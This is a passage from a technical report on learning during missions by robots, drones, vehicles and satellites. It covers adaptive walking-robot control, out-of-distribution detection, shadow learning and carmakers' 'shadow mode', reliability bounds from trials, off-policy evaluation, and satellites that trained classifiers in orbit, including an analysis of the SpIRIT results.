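A real robot cannot look up e, so the team trained a third network, φ, to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. If a leg moves less than commanded because the robot is carrying a heavy load, the estimate changes and π responds with a different gait, while all the weights stay fixed.

In simulated tests that went somewhat beyond the training conditions, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time with the full method and 52.1% without φ. A network trained on the same varied conditions, but given no estimate of them, succeeded 62.4% of the time. A version given the true conditions did only slightly better than the full method, at 76.2%. Estimating the 17 physical quantities directly gave 56.5%, which suggests that information about how to change its behaviour is more useful to the robot than the exact cause.

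The team then loaded the networks onto a real 12 kg four-legged robot without further training. The robot could carry another 12 kg, but without φ it mostly stopped moving forward with loads above 8 kg. It crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70%, although its training had included no stairs. It had no camera, and it sometimes failed after a sudden drop or when rocks blocked several legs. The indoor results come from only about five trials per task.

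Researchers have since applied similar ideas to drones. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 networks, each for a different simulated drone, and then trained a single small network to imitate them all. This network has 2,084 parameters and a memory that it updates at every step. They flew it on 10 real drones weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. *Adaptive Aerial Loco-Manipulation Policy Learning via LLM-Assisted Proactive Task Generation* (2026) reports on a drone whose balance shifts as its robotic arm moves. A fixed network using recent measurements kept the average hovering error to 3.17 cm, compared with 15.55 cm for a conventional controller. The network ran on board and used about 17% of each control cycle. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) notes that a later method, DATT, has outperformed Rapid Motor Adaptation on drones.

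Memory makes a frozen model harder to predict. The output becomes f(xₜ, hₜ; p₀) instead of f(xₜ; p₀), where hₜ is the stored history, so the same sensor reading can lead to different actions. For the walking robot, hₜ consists of 50 steps with 42 numbers each, 2,100 in total, and engineers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Each action also becomes part of the history that shapes the next one, which creates a feedback loop.

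Reproducing a failure requires a recording of that history. In Rapid Motor Adaptation it also requires the exact timing, because φ runs 10 times a second and π runs 100 times a second without a shared clock. Even so, this is easier to manage than fully active learning, because the parameters are the ones engineers tested and restarting the software clears the memory. In the walking robot, old readings drop out of φ's input after half a second, although their effects on the robot's position can last longer.

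### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Varied training and memory both work best when the vehicle meets conditions similar to those it trained on. Rana and colleagues warn that a fixed model of a truck's motion quickly loses accuracy at high speed when the terrain changes. Even when a vehicle stays within its approved conditions, its model may not have learned everything it needs.

Those approved conditions, under which the system is meant to work and has been assessed, are called its operational design domain. An input can fall within this domain and still be unfamiliar to the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads European road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the car may fail to recognise the sign because the training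 set contained too few examples. Checking the car's location could reveal the first problem but not the second. Similarly, a seabed survey could stay within its approved area and depth and still cross a bed of shell, a seabed type missing from the classifier's training data.

Hodge and colleagues use the term covariate shift for changes where the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label for a given input, p(y|x), does not. This happens when a model trained on daytime camera images is used at night. Faults can have the same effect, as when a camera starts to blur or one program sends temperatures in Fahrenheit to another that expects Celsius.

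A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives each input x a score, s(x), for how unusual it seems, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score rises as the model's confidence falls. This fails when the model is confidently wrong. The surgical-instrument classifier, for example, was more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. Other detectors measure how far an input's features are from those in the training set, but they can still miss shell if the network gives it features similar to those of rock.

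Suppose a survey vehicle takes 9,000 photographs of familiar seabed and 1,000 of shell. If its detector flags 5% of the familiar pictures and 80% of the shell pictures as unfamiliar, it raises 450 false alarms and misses 200 pictures of shell. A lower threshold would catch more shell but raise more false alarms. Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate before the mission because they have plenty of familiar pictures. They can't measure the miss rate for something they haven't thought of, so they can only test the detector on substitutes, such as pictures from another survey, and hope that the real surprise is no harder to detect.

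Looking for trends across many inputs can reveal a change even when the detector misses most individual cases. If alarms suddenly rise from 5% to 30% of pictures, the seabed has probably changed. But the vehicle needs time to collect enough pictures, and the method won't help if the detector misclassifies every picture of shell as rock.

Engineers should also set the threshold on the vehicle's own computer. In the UAVBench study, H2O Lightning's probability for the same action differed by up to 0.17 between the Mac and the board. A threshold chosen on the Mac could make the drone ask for help too often or too rarely.

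An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can respond suitably. A survey vehicle can mark the pictures for a scientist and carry on. A drone near obstacles may need to slow down or hand control to a simpler program. Neither response trains the model to recognise what triggered the alarm.

### Retraining between missions

To correct the model itself, engineers collect the mission data, label what they need and train a new version on the ground. They then have to compress and convert it again, and test it on the old classes as well as the new one. Keeping the old file lets them go back to it if the new version does worse.

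Recordings can show whether a model needs retraining. AlphaTruck's engineers replay a drive and compare the path each model predicted with the path the truck took. They can correct a simple equation by adjusting its settings, but a learned model may need retraining. Data from each mission go into the next round of training.

Training may be a small part of the delay. The walking robot's networks took about 27 hours to train on an ordinary desktop computer with one graphics processor, and RAPTOR took about 36 hours on a laptop. Testing on the final computer can add hours more. At its measured speed, LFM2 needs about three and a half hours to answer all 2,000 UAVBench questions on the RB3. An underwater vehicle also has to return, and someone has to label its pictures.

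InnoCube gives a rough example of the total delay. Before the first test in orbit, its operators limited how fast the satellite could turn, and the team later retrained the network on Earth to respect the new limit. The original network first controlled the satellite on 30 October, and the earliest reported manoeuvre with the retrained version was on 8 December, 39 days later. In between, the satellite also became able to run a list of commands while out of contact, so retraining may account for only part of the delay.

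How much the delay matters depends on how serious each mistake is and how long the new conditions last. A shell bed will probably still be there in a month, so a survey vehicle can photograph it, return to base and go back with a better classifier. A truck that drives onto wet clay at 10 m/s has to adjust within about a second, far too soon for retraining off the vehicle to help.

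## What is gained by learning without acting on it?

Shadow learning can't help a truck that has just driven onto wet clay either, because q, the copy that learns from the clay, doesn't steer. But the truck comes back with a candidate model already trained on the clay and a record of where the candidate's outputs differed from the acting model's.

If the vehicle can bring back all its recordings, engineers can retrain the model ashore instead. Shadow learning is therefore most useful when a vehicle gathers more data than it can store or send, or when the next mission starts too soon for retraining.

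### One model acts while a copy learns

On the seabed survey, shadow learning would work like this:

1. The camera takes a picture, and the software gives it to both p₀ and q.
2. The vehicle acts only on p₀'s answer.
3. The software records both answers and saves the picture if they differ.
4. If a label becomes available, for example from a second sensor, the training software uses it to update q.
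5. After the mission, engineers stop the training, save q and decide whether to adopt it.

The software has to record q's answer before training on the picture, or the comparison won't be fair.

Saving only the pictures on which the models disagree keeps the record small. If they differ on 300 of 10,000 pictures, a marine scientist can check those 300 in an afternoon. However, q starts as an exact copy of p₀, so both models can make the same mistakes. If both label shell as rock, the software discards the picture. Saving a random sample of the pictures on which they agree would let the scientist find some of these shared mistakes.

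A disagreement doesn't show which model is right, so q still needs labels. When a person is driving, their actions can supply the labels, but an uncrewed vehicle has no driver to copy. *Real-time End-to-End Federated Learning* (2021), which describes training a steering model across several cars, cites earlier work that treated drivers' steering as the correct answer.

### What carmakers mean by "shadow mode"

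Carmakers mostly use the term "shadow mode" to mean shadow testing, in which engineers train a candidate model elsewhere and it stays fixed while it runs beside the acting system.

Porsche's *The Big Loop*, a company account from 2021, describes a cruise control that tries to predict when another car will cut in. Software in the test car picks out scenes that the existing system handled badly and sends them to a server after collecting five. All the training happens on the server, which generates variations of each scene in a simulator and trains a new network on them. Porsche says the car could then run this network in the background, with the same sensor data, while the old cruise control still operated the accelerator and brake. If the network predicted a cut-in that didn't happen, Porsche would reject the network.

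Tesla described something similar, on a much larger scale, in a letter to California's vehicle regulator that Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018. Features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls" on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, so Tesla can compare them with its existing driver assistance and with human drivers. In a later statement, quoted by Electrek, Tesla used the same term for collecting data about particular road situations to train its system.

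That training also happened away from the cars. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Tesla built one version of its vision system by sending models to cars in "ghost mode", watching their predictions, collecting examples like the ones they got wrong, and retraining. It repeated this cycle seven times. The labels came partly from large neural networks that were too slow to run in a car. Press reports can blur where the training happens. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) describes the network as "watching and learning" whether the driver assistance is on or off. Tesla's fleet helped improve the model, but nothing in these accounts suggests that an individual car changed its own copy.

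Shadow mode can include learning on board. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) mentions federated learning as an alternative to training in the cloud. Each car trains its own copy of the model and shares the parameter changes instead of the raw data. This is shadow learning if the copy doesn't influence the driving.

Some researchers use "shadow mode" for systems that do act on what they learn. In *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, Gassert and Althoff (2024) apply the term to a learner that trains beside an existing controller and takes over wherever it predicts better performance. By the definitions used here, this is fully active learning.

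### Keeping the learner from disturbing the acting model

A learner that sends no commands can still change a vehicle's behaviour by delaying the model that does. Suppose the truck's acting model needs 20 milliseconds to turn a picture into a steering command, and training runs on the same graphics processor in 60-millisecond batches that the computer can't interrupt. If a picture arrives just after a batch begins, the steering command comes after 80 milliseconds instead of 20. At 10 m/s, the truck travels 80 cm in that time instead of 20 cm, so it turns 60 cm later than it would have without the learner, even though the steering command is the same.

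*Fulcrum* (Prashanthi S. K., Taluri and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of delay on a Jetson computer, running training and inference together for a small image network in ten set-ups with deadlines of 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. When the graphics processor's own scheduler divided the time, more than a quarter of the answers often came late, and occasionally more than half did. Giving inference a higher priority didn't solve the problem, because training work already under way could still hold it up.

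They fixed it with a scheduler that runs one job at a time and starts a training batch only if it can finish before the next deadline. Every answer then arrived on time, although training sometimes slowed down because the processor was idle in gaps too short for a whole batch. The truck could use the same method. If pictures arrive every 100 milliseconds and inference takes 20 milliseconds, one 60-millisecond batch fits into each gap. But a truck at 10 m/s travels 6 to 12 metres within the deadlines used in these tests, so steering would need much shorter deadlines. Each run lasted only one to three minutes, which is too short to show what happens as a computer heats up.

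Power is harder to limit than time, because a Jetson has no setting that caps it. Engineers instead have to choose among thousands of combinations of active processor cores and clock speeds. In the fastest mode, one pass through a training set drew 51.1 W and took 3.1 minutes. In a slow mode, it drew 14.7 W and took 25.6 minutes. Although the slow mode draws less power, it uses more than twice as much energy for the same training, about 23 kilojoules compared with 9.5. It also slows the acting model, since the setting applies to the whole computer. Inference on a batch of 64 images took 102 milliseconds in the fast mode and 1,026 in the slow one.

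Heat can also slow the acting model, as it did on AlphaTruck, and a learner running beside it would add to the heat. A shadow learner therefore needs to stop training above a set temperature, as well as below a set battery level.

The learner should also be able to read the sensor data but not write to p₀, and its memory use should have a fixed limit. On Jetson computers, as *Pagoda* (2025) explains, the main processor and the graphics processor share memory, so a training job that takes too much leaves less for navigation. Storage needs a limit too, or the saved disagreements could fill the disk and leave no room for the survey.

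A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated parts, can enforce some of these limits. *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates* (Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of one in a laboratory model of a car's electronics, connected to a driving simulator. Each part has its own limits on processor cores and memory. A new version of a function can run beside the old one while a monitor checks its behaviour, and the car can quickly return to the old version after an error. The hypervisor itself uses some processor time. It may also leave the graphics processor undivided, because Jetsons lack the built-in features that servers use to split theirs.

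Disconnecting the controls gives a stronger guarantee, but only against unwanted commands. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car that can electronically disconnect its self-driving software from the steering, brakes and accelerator while its sensors and computers keep running. This works because a person is driving. On an uncrewed vehicle, the acting model has to stay connected, and that model often shares a computer with the learner.

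Engineers can test whether training affects the vehicle's behaviour by replaying a recorded mission on its computer with training on and then off. The acting model's outputs should be the same both times, and its slowest response should be no slower with training on. The slowest response matters more than the average because a single late command can make a truck hit a tree. Engineers should also check who can see q's outputs. If operators redirect the vehicle during the mission because of them, the learning has affected its behaviour.

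### How many trials does a candidate need?

Before adopting q, engineers need evidence that it rarely fails. Suppose they run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this happening is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. Engineers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that q fails no more than once in 1,000 trials. If they see one failure in those 3,000, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630.

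Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety figures that supports its application for European approval, reports no safety-critical events in over 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities. That would put the upper bound on the event rate at about 1 in 77,000 tests. It also reports 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system, which gives an upper bound of about one such collision per 264,000 miles. Those tests weren't shadow tests, because the system was driving. A person could intervene, so the bounds describe the software and its supervisor together.

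The trials also have to be independent, which is difficult to arrange. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) investigates whether wrongly assuming independence makes such claims too optimistic. This can easily happen when the tests are near copies of each other. If a survey vehicle takes 3,000 pictures of 30 patches of seabed, and q is either right or wrong about a whole patch, there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

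The time needed to collect the evidence also depends on what counts as a trial. A camera that takes a picture every second needs 50 minutes for 3,000 pictures. Testing whether q can cope with something that happens once per dive takes 3,000 dives for the same bound. A carmaker with hundreds of thousands of cars can wait for rare events, but the owner of one underwater vehicle can't.

The bound applies only to a fixed candidate, so engineers have to stop training q and save it before they start counting. Suppose training changes q after every 100 pictures, and q makes no mistakes in 3,000. That record covers 30 different versions, and the last was tested on at most 100 new pictures, so its bound is about 3%. Earlier successes are encouraging, but a single update can make a model worse on something it used to get right. A vehicle with enough memory to store a third set of weights could test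 the saved version while another copy goes on learning.

Testing many candidates also raises the chance that one passes by luck. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If engineers test 20 such candidates on separate data, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. They should either decide in advance which version to test or retest the winner on new data.

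A candidate that passes may need regulatory approval as well as the engineers' approval. Guissouma and colleagues note that UN rules require a new approval when a software update affects a road vehicle's safety.

### A candidate that has never been in control

The main objection to all this evidence is that a shadow model is never tested on the consequences of its own choices. Suppose the truck's acting model, p₀, keeps it in the middle of a track, while the shadow model, q, would let its heading drift 1° to the right. Because p₀ keeps correcting the course, every new picture comes from the middle of the track, and the record shows only a long series of small disagreements. If q were steering, the truck would move 17 cm sideways each second. After five seconds it would be almost 90 cm off course, and q would receive pictures of the verge unlike any in its training or testing.

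A harmless version of q could produce the same record. It might also drift by 1° in the middle of the track but steer back firmly once it was 20 cm off centre. Pictures taken in the middle cannot distinguish the two versions.

Researchers who train robots know this problem well. *UniBYD* (2025), on teaching robotic hands, notes that a slight deviation in one action changes the next state, and the errors then compound. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the same problem for any model that learns only from recorded actions, because in use it may reach combinations of situation and action that the recordings barely cover.

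How much the objection matters depends on the model's job. If the seabed classifier only labels pictures for scientists, its answers don't affect where the camera goes, so the shadow record is a fair preview. Even when a model acts, the effect can be small. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) calculated a tuning number for a robot controlled by a frozen model, first from recorded demonstrations and then from runs with the model in control. The two values were within 0.05 of each other, and the robot succeeded about equally often with either. This result is encouraging for setting one number, but judging whether a new model can steer is much harder.

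### Estimating from another model's choices

Importance weighting is a partial answer to the objection. It uses the results of the acting model's choices to estimate how well q would have done. Each result counts for more if q would have made that choice more often than the acting model, and for less if q would have made it less often. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives the weight as

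wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the action taken, μ is the acting model's probability of choosing that action, and π is the candidate's. If vᵢ is the result, the estimate for the candidate is the average of wᵢvᵢ.

Suppose a drone can pass an obstacle on either side, and the acting model chooses partly at random. It has passed 1,000 obstacles:

| Side | Acting model's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Times chosen | Successes |
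|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 | 900 | 720 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 100 | 95 |

The acting model succeeded 81.5% of the time. The weighted estimate of the candidate's success rate is (720 × 1/9 + 95 × 9)/1,000, or 93.5%, although the candidate has never flown the drone.

This estimate relies heavily on the 100 passes on the right. The effective sample size, nₑ = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², measures how heavily. Here it is about 123, so the 1,000 recorded passes give roughly as much information as 123 passes with the candidate in control. When the effective sample size is small, engineers can't tell how good the candidate is.

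The method gets much weaker when one choice leads to another. The weight for a whole sequence of actions is the product of the ratios for each step (*Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, 2017). If each flight passes five obstacles, about 35,000 recorded flights are only as useful as one flight with the candidate in control. The estimate is still right on average, but its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps (*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, 2022), and steering a truck takes many steps a second.

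Reweighting fails completely when the acting model never makes the candidate's choice. If the acting model always passes on the left, μ is zero for the right, and there are no results to reweight. The effective sample size can still be high. If the candidate would go left half the time, every recorded pass has a weight of 0.5, and nₑ is the full 1,000, although the data contain no evidence about half of the candidate's choices. The average weight should be close to 1, so an average of 0.5 shows that something is wrong. But if the candidate would go right only once in 100 times, the average would be 0.99, which is easy to overlook. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) makes the general point that the weights can't reveal such gaps, because the cases that would expose them are almost never in the data.

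This seriously limits shadow learning, because a frozen steering model normally gives the same command every time it receives the same input. Engineers could add some randomness to the choice of command, but the vehicle would then sometimes carry out commands that score below the acting model's top choice, and it would lose some of the predictability that made shadow learning attractive.

A simulator can fill some of the gaps. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform for self-driving cars that copies the scene into a simulator whenever the safety driver takes over. The software then carries on driving there, to show whether it would have coped without help. Engineers could do the same at each disagreement between p₀ and q, but the result would be only as good as the simulator. According to *Building the driver of the future* (Haq, 2026), General Motors can simulate about 100 years of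 driving a day but still tests its system on public roads under human supervision, because no simulation reproduces all the complexity of real driving.

In Gassert and Althoff's experiment, the existing controller moves a simulated point straight towards a goal and gets stuck whenever a wall is in the way. A learner that only observed this controller would repeatedly see the front of the wall but never the way round it. It can reach the positions on that route only if it sometimes takes control. Even then, one version of their learner came to rely on the existing controller and never searched for a better route.

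## What have satellites that trained models in orbit shown?

A satellite's radio link often can't carry the data needed to retrain its model on Earth, so satellites are a natural place to try onboard learning. A few have now trained small models in orbit to sort images or sensor readings. None of these models is known to have controlled how its satellite moved.

### Retraining on Earth

Engineers usually update a satellite's model by retraining it on the ground, as ESA's *On-Board Software as a Service for Machine Learning* (2022) explains.

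In December 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) launched OPS-SAT, a CubeSat for testing other people's software in orbit. Its experimental computer had an 800 MHz dual-core processor and 1 GB of memory. Early in the mission, the satellite didn't point reliably, so most of the pictures it sent down were useless. Labrèche and Mladenov's *Open-Source Software in Space Operations* describes how the team labelled 4,705 small previews by hand, 85.4% of them as "bad", and used them to train an image classifier on Earth. The classifier was frozen when they sent it up, but the satellite used it to discard bad pictures before transmission.

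IRT Saint Exupéry, a French research institute, built cloud-detecting networks for the same satellite. *CIAR Project OPS Satellites IA* reports that the team refined them with pictures from the mission and updated them from the ground. The institute claims that its remote update of a neural network on OPS-SAT was a European first (IRT Saint Exupéry, 2021).

### OrbitAI, SaaSyML and HOPAS

OrbitAI moved the training onto OPS-SAT itself. Its models used online learning to recognise when sunlight could damage the camera's lens. Labrèche reports in *OPS-SAT OrbitAI* that one model reached an F1 score of 95% and a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 89%.

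*On-Board Software as a Service for Machine Learning* (Guzman, Labrèche and colleagues, 2022) describes a later reconstruction of OrbitAI that labelled a reading 1 if a sensor value was below 1.0472 and 0 otherwise. That number is 60° in radians, so the value was probably an angle to the Sun. If OrbitAI used the same rule, no person had to label its readings. A model trained this way can at best match the rule, so it is useful mainly as a substitute when the sensor used for labelling fails.

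Labrèche says that the models "can be used" to protect the lens, but reports only prediction scores and gives no example of the satellite acting on a prediction. ESA's list of OPS-SAT's achievements includes the first "in-orbit operational use" of an AI model for fault detection, but doesn't name the experiment. It is therefore unclear whether OrbitAI ever affected the satellite's behaviour.

SaaSyML was a follow-up that would have let any OPS-SAT experimenter train models on board by requesting data, choosing an algorithm and supplying a labelling rule. Guzman and colleagues tested the whole process on a ground copy of the satellite's hardware, with ten simulated users at once. They also used a local computer to train eight classifiers for the lens problem on 1,190 records. As of November 2022, they had not yet deployed SaaSyML in orbit but planned to do so next.

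Airbus planned a more ambitious system called HOPAS. An ordinary controller calculates how hard to turn the satellite, and a neural network adds a correction. The network would keep learning by trial and error while it helped to point the satellite, so HOPAS is an example of fully active learning. Airbus developed it after unexpected friction disturbed the reaction wheels of the Solar Orbiter spacecraft in 2020. In simulations of that problem, HOPAS pointed the spacecraft almost ten times more accurately than hand-tuned settings did.

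Only the supporting software flew. *Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware* (Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-hour test of whether the software could read the satellite's orientation. It was meant to get a reading every half second, but some readings took more than two seconds and one took over 13. The data connection failed completely for the last hour. In late November 2022, the team sent a fixed sequence of commands to the satellite's wheels and found a sign error in its software.

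Faults on the satellite and at the ground station used up much of the remaining time. ESA's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022) concludes that such problems "prevented the team from testing the AI algorithm itself". In 2023, Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues had yet to run that test, and Djebko and colleagues later wrote that AI control with HOPAS had been tested only in simulation and on the ground. OPS-SAT completed its final orbit on 22 May 2024, according to Mission Control, a Canadian company that had also run an experiment on it.

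### Training a cloud detector in 1.5 seconds

In autumn 2022, a team led by the University of Oxford sent a training program to ION SCV004, a satellite run by the company D-Orbit. The satellite had a quad-core processor of the type used in ordinary PCs, 2 GB of memory and a separate chip that could speed up inference.

Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2023), in *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites*, divided the work between a large frozen network and a tiny trainable one. The frozen network, RaVAEn, had been trained on Earth to compress satellite images. It reduced each tile of 32 by 32 pixels, with four colour bands, from 4,096 numbers to 128. The trainable network, a single layer with 128 weights and one bias, classified the tile as containing cloud or not.

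The team trained this layer in orbit on 1,305 tiles. RaVAEn could process 225 tiles in 0.11 seconds, so compressing all 1,305 took about 0.64 seconds. Each pass through the compressed tiles took 0.091 seconds, so ten passes took 0.91 seconds. The total of about 1.55 seconds is close to the 1.5 seconds the university reports for the whole process. On other tiles, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.956.

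This experiment avoided the hardest parts of learning during a mission. The images came from Sentinel-2, a different satellite programme, and the labels were ready before training began. The classifier didn't have to adapt to a new camera or changed conditions, and nothing on the satellite depended on its output. Růžička and colleagues describe the task as a demonstration and the training time as their main interest.

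They suggest that a future satellite could get labels in orbit by carrying a sample with known properties in its instrument, photographing a place whose condition is known, or receiving labels from a satellite with better instruments.

### Which satellite was first?

The University of Oxford's *Researchers successfully train a machine learning model in outer space* presents the RaVAEn experiment as the first of its kind. ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS* also calls it a world first. But ESA's own list of firsts credits OPS-SAT with the first successful retraining of an onboard AI model "with live in-flight data". The list doesn't name the experiment, but the description fits OrbitAI.

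OrbitAI has the better claim to be the first of these to train a model in orbit. Even its follow-up, SaaSyML, began in April 2022, months before the Oxford team sent up its program. OrbitAI also learned from readings that the satellite had just taken, while the RaVAEn classifier learned from a prepared set of images. Růžička and colleagues also claim, more narrowly, the first "few-shot" training on a satellite (training from a small number of examples), which could still be true if OrbitAI came first.

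The most recent claim comes from SpIRIT, a small Australian satellite. In *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*, Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues say it was the first publicly reported case of a model adapting to new data in orbit without routinely sending training images to the ground or new weights to the satellite. OrbitAI seems to meet much of that description too. SpIRIT's work is more clearly new in that its team corrected an image classifier it had trained before launch, then compared the old and new versions on the same images.

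### Sending labels instead of weights

SpIRIT had six cameras and a Jetson Nano computer. Its cloud classifier had 22 layers and about 2.5 million parameters. Before launch, the team trained it on 76,800 Sentinel-2 tiles, labelling a tile "cloudy" if clouds covered more than 20% of it. In orbit, the classifier had to work on pictures from SpIRIT's own cameras, in which each pixel covered about 200 metres of ground.

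The satellite could send down about 1 MB a day and receive about 100 KB, shared with its other instruments. If the classifier had the whole allowance, and each weight took 4 bytes, the transfers would take this long:

| Data | Direction | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full picture | Down | 6–7 MB | 6–7 days |
| One preview | Down | 500 KB | Half a day |
| All 128 pictures in the mission's set | Down | About 830 MB | More than two years |
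| All the classifier's weights | Up | 10 MB | 100 days |
| Ten labels | Up | A few bytes, plus picture names | Far less than a day |

If each weight were stored in one byte, uploading the weights would still take 25 days. The team therefore left the pictures on board and uploaded labels.

First, the satellite ran its original classifier on all 128 pictures. It could process only 20 per session, so this took seven sessions over several weeks. For each picture, it sent down the time, the location and the classifier's raw score, ℓ, which becomes a probability of cloud through

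p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

On the ground, the team looked up cloud cover in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, at 36 points around the centre of each picture. They labelled a picture cloudy if the average cover was more than 20%. If the standard deviation between the points was at least 20 percentage points, a person labelled the picture from a preview instead. The weather data provided 101 labels and people provided 27. Downloading 27 previews, at 500 KB each, would use the whole downlink for almost two weeks.

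The team could send up only ten labels for a training session. They chose the pictures for which the classifier's probability of cloud, after a correction described below, differed most from the cloud cover in the weather data. In all ten, the classifier predicted cloud where the weather data indicated clear sky, so all ten labels were "clear".

The Jetson then trained the final layer for five passes over the ten pictures, one picture at a time, for a total of 50 steps. Freezing the other layers reduced the computation needed. People had approved the labels, but nobody tested the new weights before the satellite ran them. The model's outputs were used in a test on stored pictures, with no reported effect on the satellite's operation.

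It may also have been possible to train the final layer on the ground within the same limits. If that layer takes 1,024 inputs, as in the earlier memory example, the satellite could have sent down those numbers instead of the picture, at about 4 KB per picture. All 128 sets would have fitted into about half a day's downlink, and the retrained layer would have needed only 4 KB of uplink. The 100-day upload is a strong reason not to replace the whole network, but a much weaker reason not to train the final layer on Earth.

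### Did SpIRIT's update work?

The team planned to run the new classifier on the 118 pictures it hadn't trained on, but recovered results for only 20. Soon afterwards, faults on the satellite forced it into end-of-life operations, and the team lost reliable access to the Jetson. The other test sessions and the planned further rounds of training never happened.

Of the 20 pictures, 17 were labelled "cloudy" and three "clear". The table gives the classifier's scores before and after training, and the score for answering "cloudy" every time.

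| Version | Correct out of 20 | Cloudy pictures recognised | Clear pictures recognised | F1 | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 of 17 | 1 of 3 | 0.100 | 0.284 |
| Original, calibrated | 8 | 7 of 17 | 1 of 3 | 0.538 | 0.284 |
| After training in orbit | 19 | 17 of 17 | 2 of 3 | 0.971 | 0.794 |
| Always "cloudy" | 17 | 17 of 17 | 0 of 3 | 0.919 | 0.500 |

Joukhadar and colleagues emphasise the rise in F1 from 0.100 to 0.971, but the original classifier did so badly that almost any change towards answering "cloudy" would have helped. A classifier that always answered "cloudy" would have a precision of 17/20 and find every cloudy picture, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.85 / 1.85, or about 0.92. The trained classifier beats that by only 0.05, which amounts to two more pictures classified correctly.

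It is fairer to compare the model trained in orbit with a calibrated version of the original. The team had adjusted the conversion from raw scores to probabilities and raised the threshold for answering "cloudy" to 0.685, without changing any weights. This raised F1 to 0.538 on the same 20 pictures, so training in orbit added 0.433. Across all 128 pictures, calibration alone doubled F1 from 0.296 to 0.596, but this was still worse than always answering "cloudy", which would have scored about 0.85.

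ROC AUC is more informative here because always giving the same answer doesn't raise it. It is the chance that a randomly chosen cloudy picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ROC AUC rose from 0.284 to 0.794.

That figure rests on very little evidence because only three of the 20 pictures were clear. AUC compares each cloudy picture with each clear one, so a single clear picture affects a third of the 51 comparisons. When the team repeatedly resampled the 20 results, the middle 95% of AUC values ran from 0 to 0.765 before training and from 0.412 to 1 afterwards. The ranges overlap, and the second includes 0.5, which is chance level. The original classifier had an AUC of 0.555 on the full set of 128, so the 20 recovered pictures were unusually hard for it. That probably made the improvement look larger than it would on the full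 set.

The labels also make the result less certain, because 16 of the 20 came from weather data. The test therefore largely measures agreement with a weather reconstruction, which may miss or misplace clouds. Joukhadar and colleagues point out that F1 stayed above 0.90 for any threshold between 0.01 and 0.97, but this doesn't show that the new version could recognise clear sky, because a classifier that always answers "cloudy" also scores above 0.90. The new version gave one of the three clear pictures a cloud probability of 1.000, so no sensible threshold would classify that picture as clear.

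The direction of the change is also odd. All ten training labels were "clear", yet the number of "cloudy" answers rose from three to 18. For a picture with label y, where "clear" is 0, the error grows with the raw score at a rate of p − y. This is positive for a clear picture, so each training step lowers that picture's score. If the final layer's inputs are f(x) for the training picture and f(x′) for another picture, a step of size η of plain gradient descent changes the second picture's score by

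−ηp (f(x)·f(x′) + 1)

The second picture's score rises only if f(x)·f(x′) is below −1, which means the two sets of inputs point in largely opposite directions. Clear and cloudy pictures could meet this condition, and SpIRIT's optimiser, AdamW, scales its steps differently. Still, the paper doesn't explain why training only on clear skies made the classifier so much more likely to answer "cloudy". Running both versions of the classifier on the other 98 pictures would have helped show whether it had learned to tell clear pictures from cloudy ones or had mostly shifted towards the more common answer.

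SpIRIT showed that people could select labels on Earth, send them over a very low-bandwidth link and use them to change a working classifier in orbit. It gave only weak evidence that the new classifier was better than a trivial rule.

### Learning to control a satellite

The flights are good evidence that small satellites can train small classifiers. They used modest commercial processors, and training took little time because frozen networks did most of the processing. A bad classifier of this kind wastes a photograph or some radio time, but a bad pointing controller can turn the solar panels away from the Sun or the antenna away from the ground station, which could prevent operators from sending a correction.

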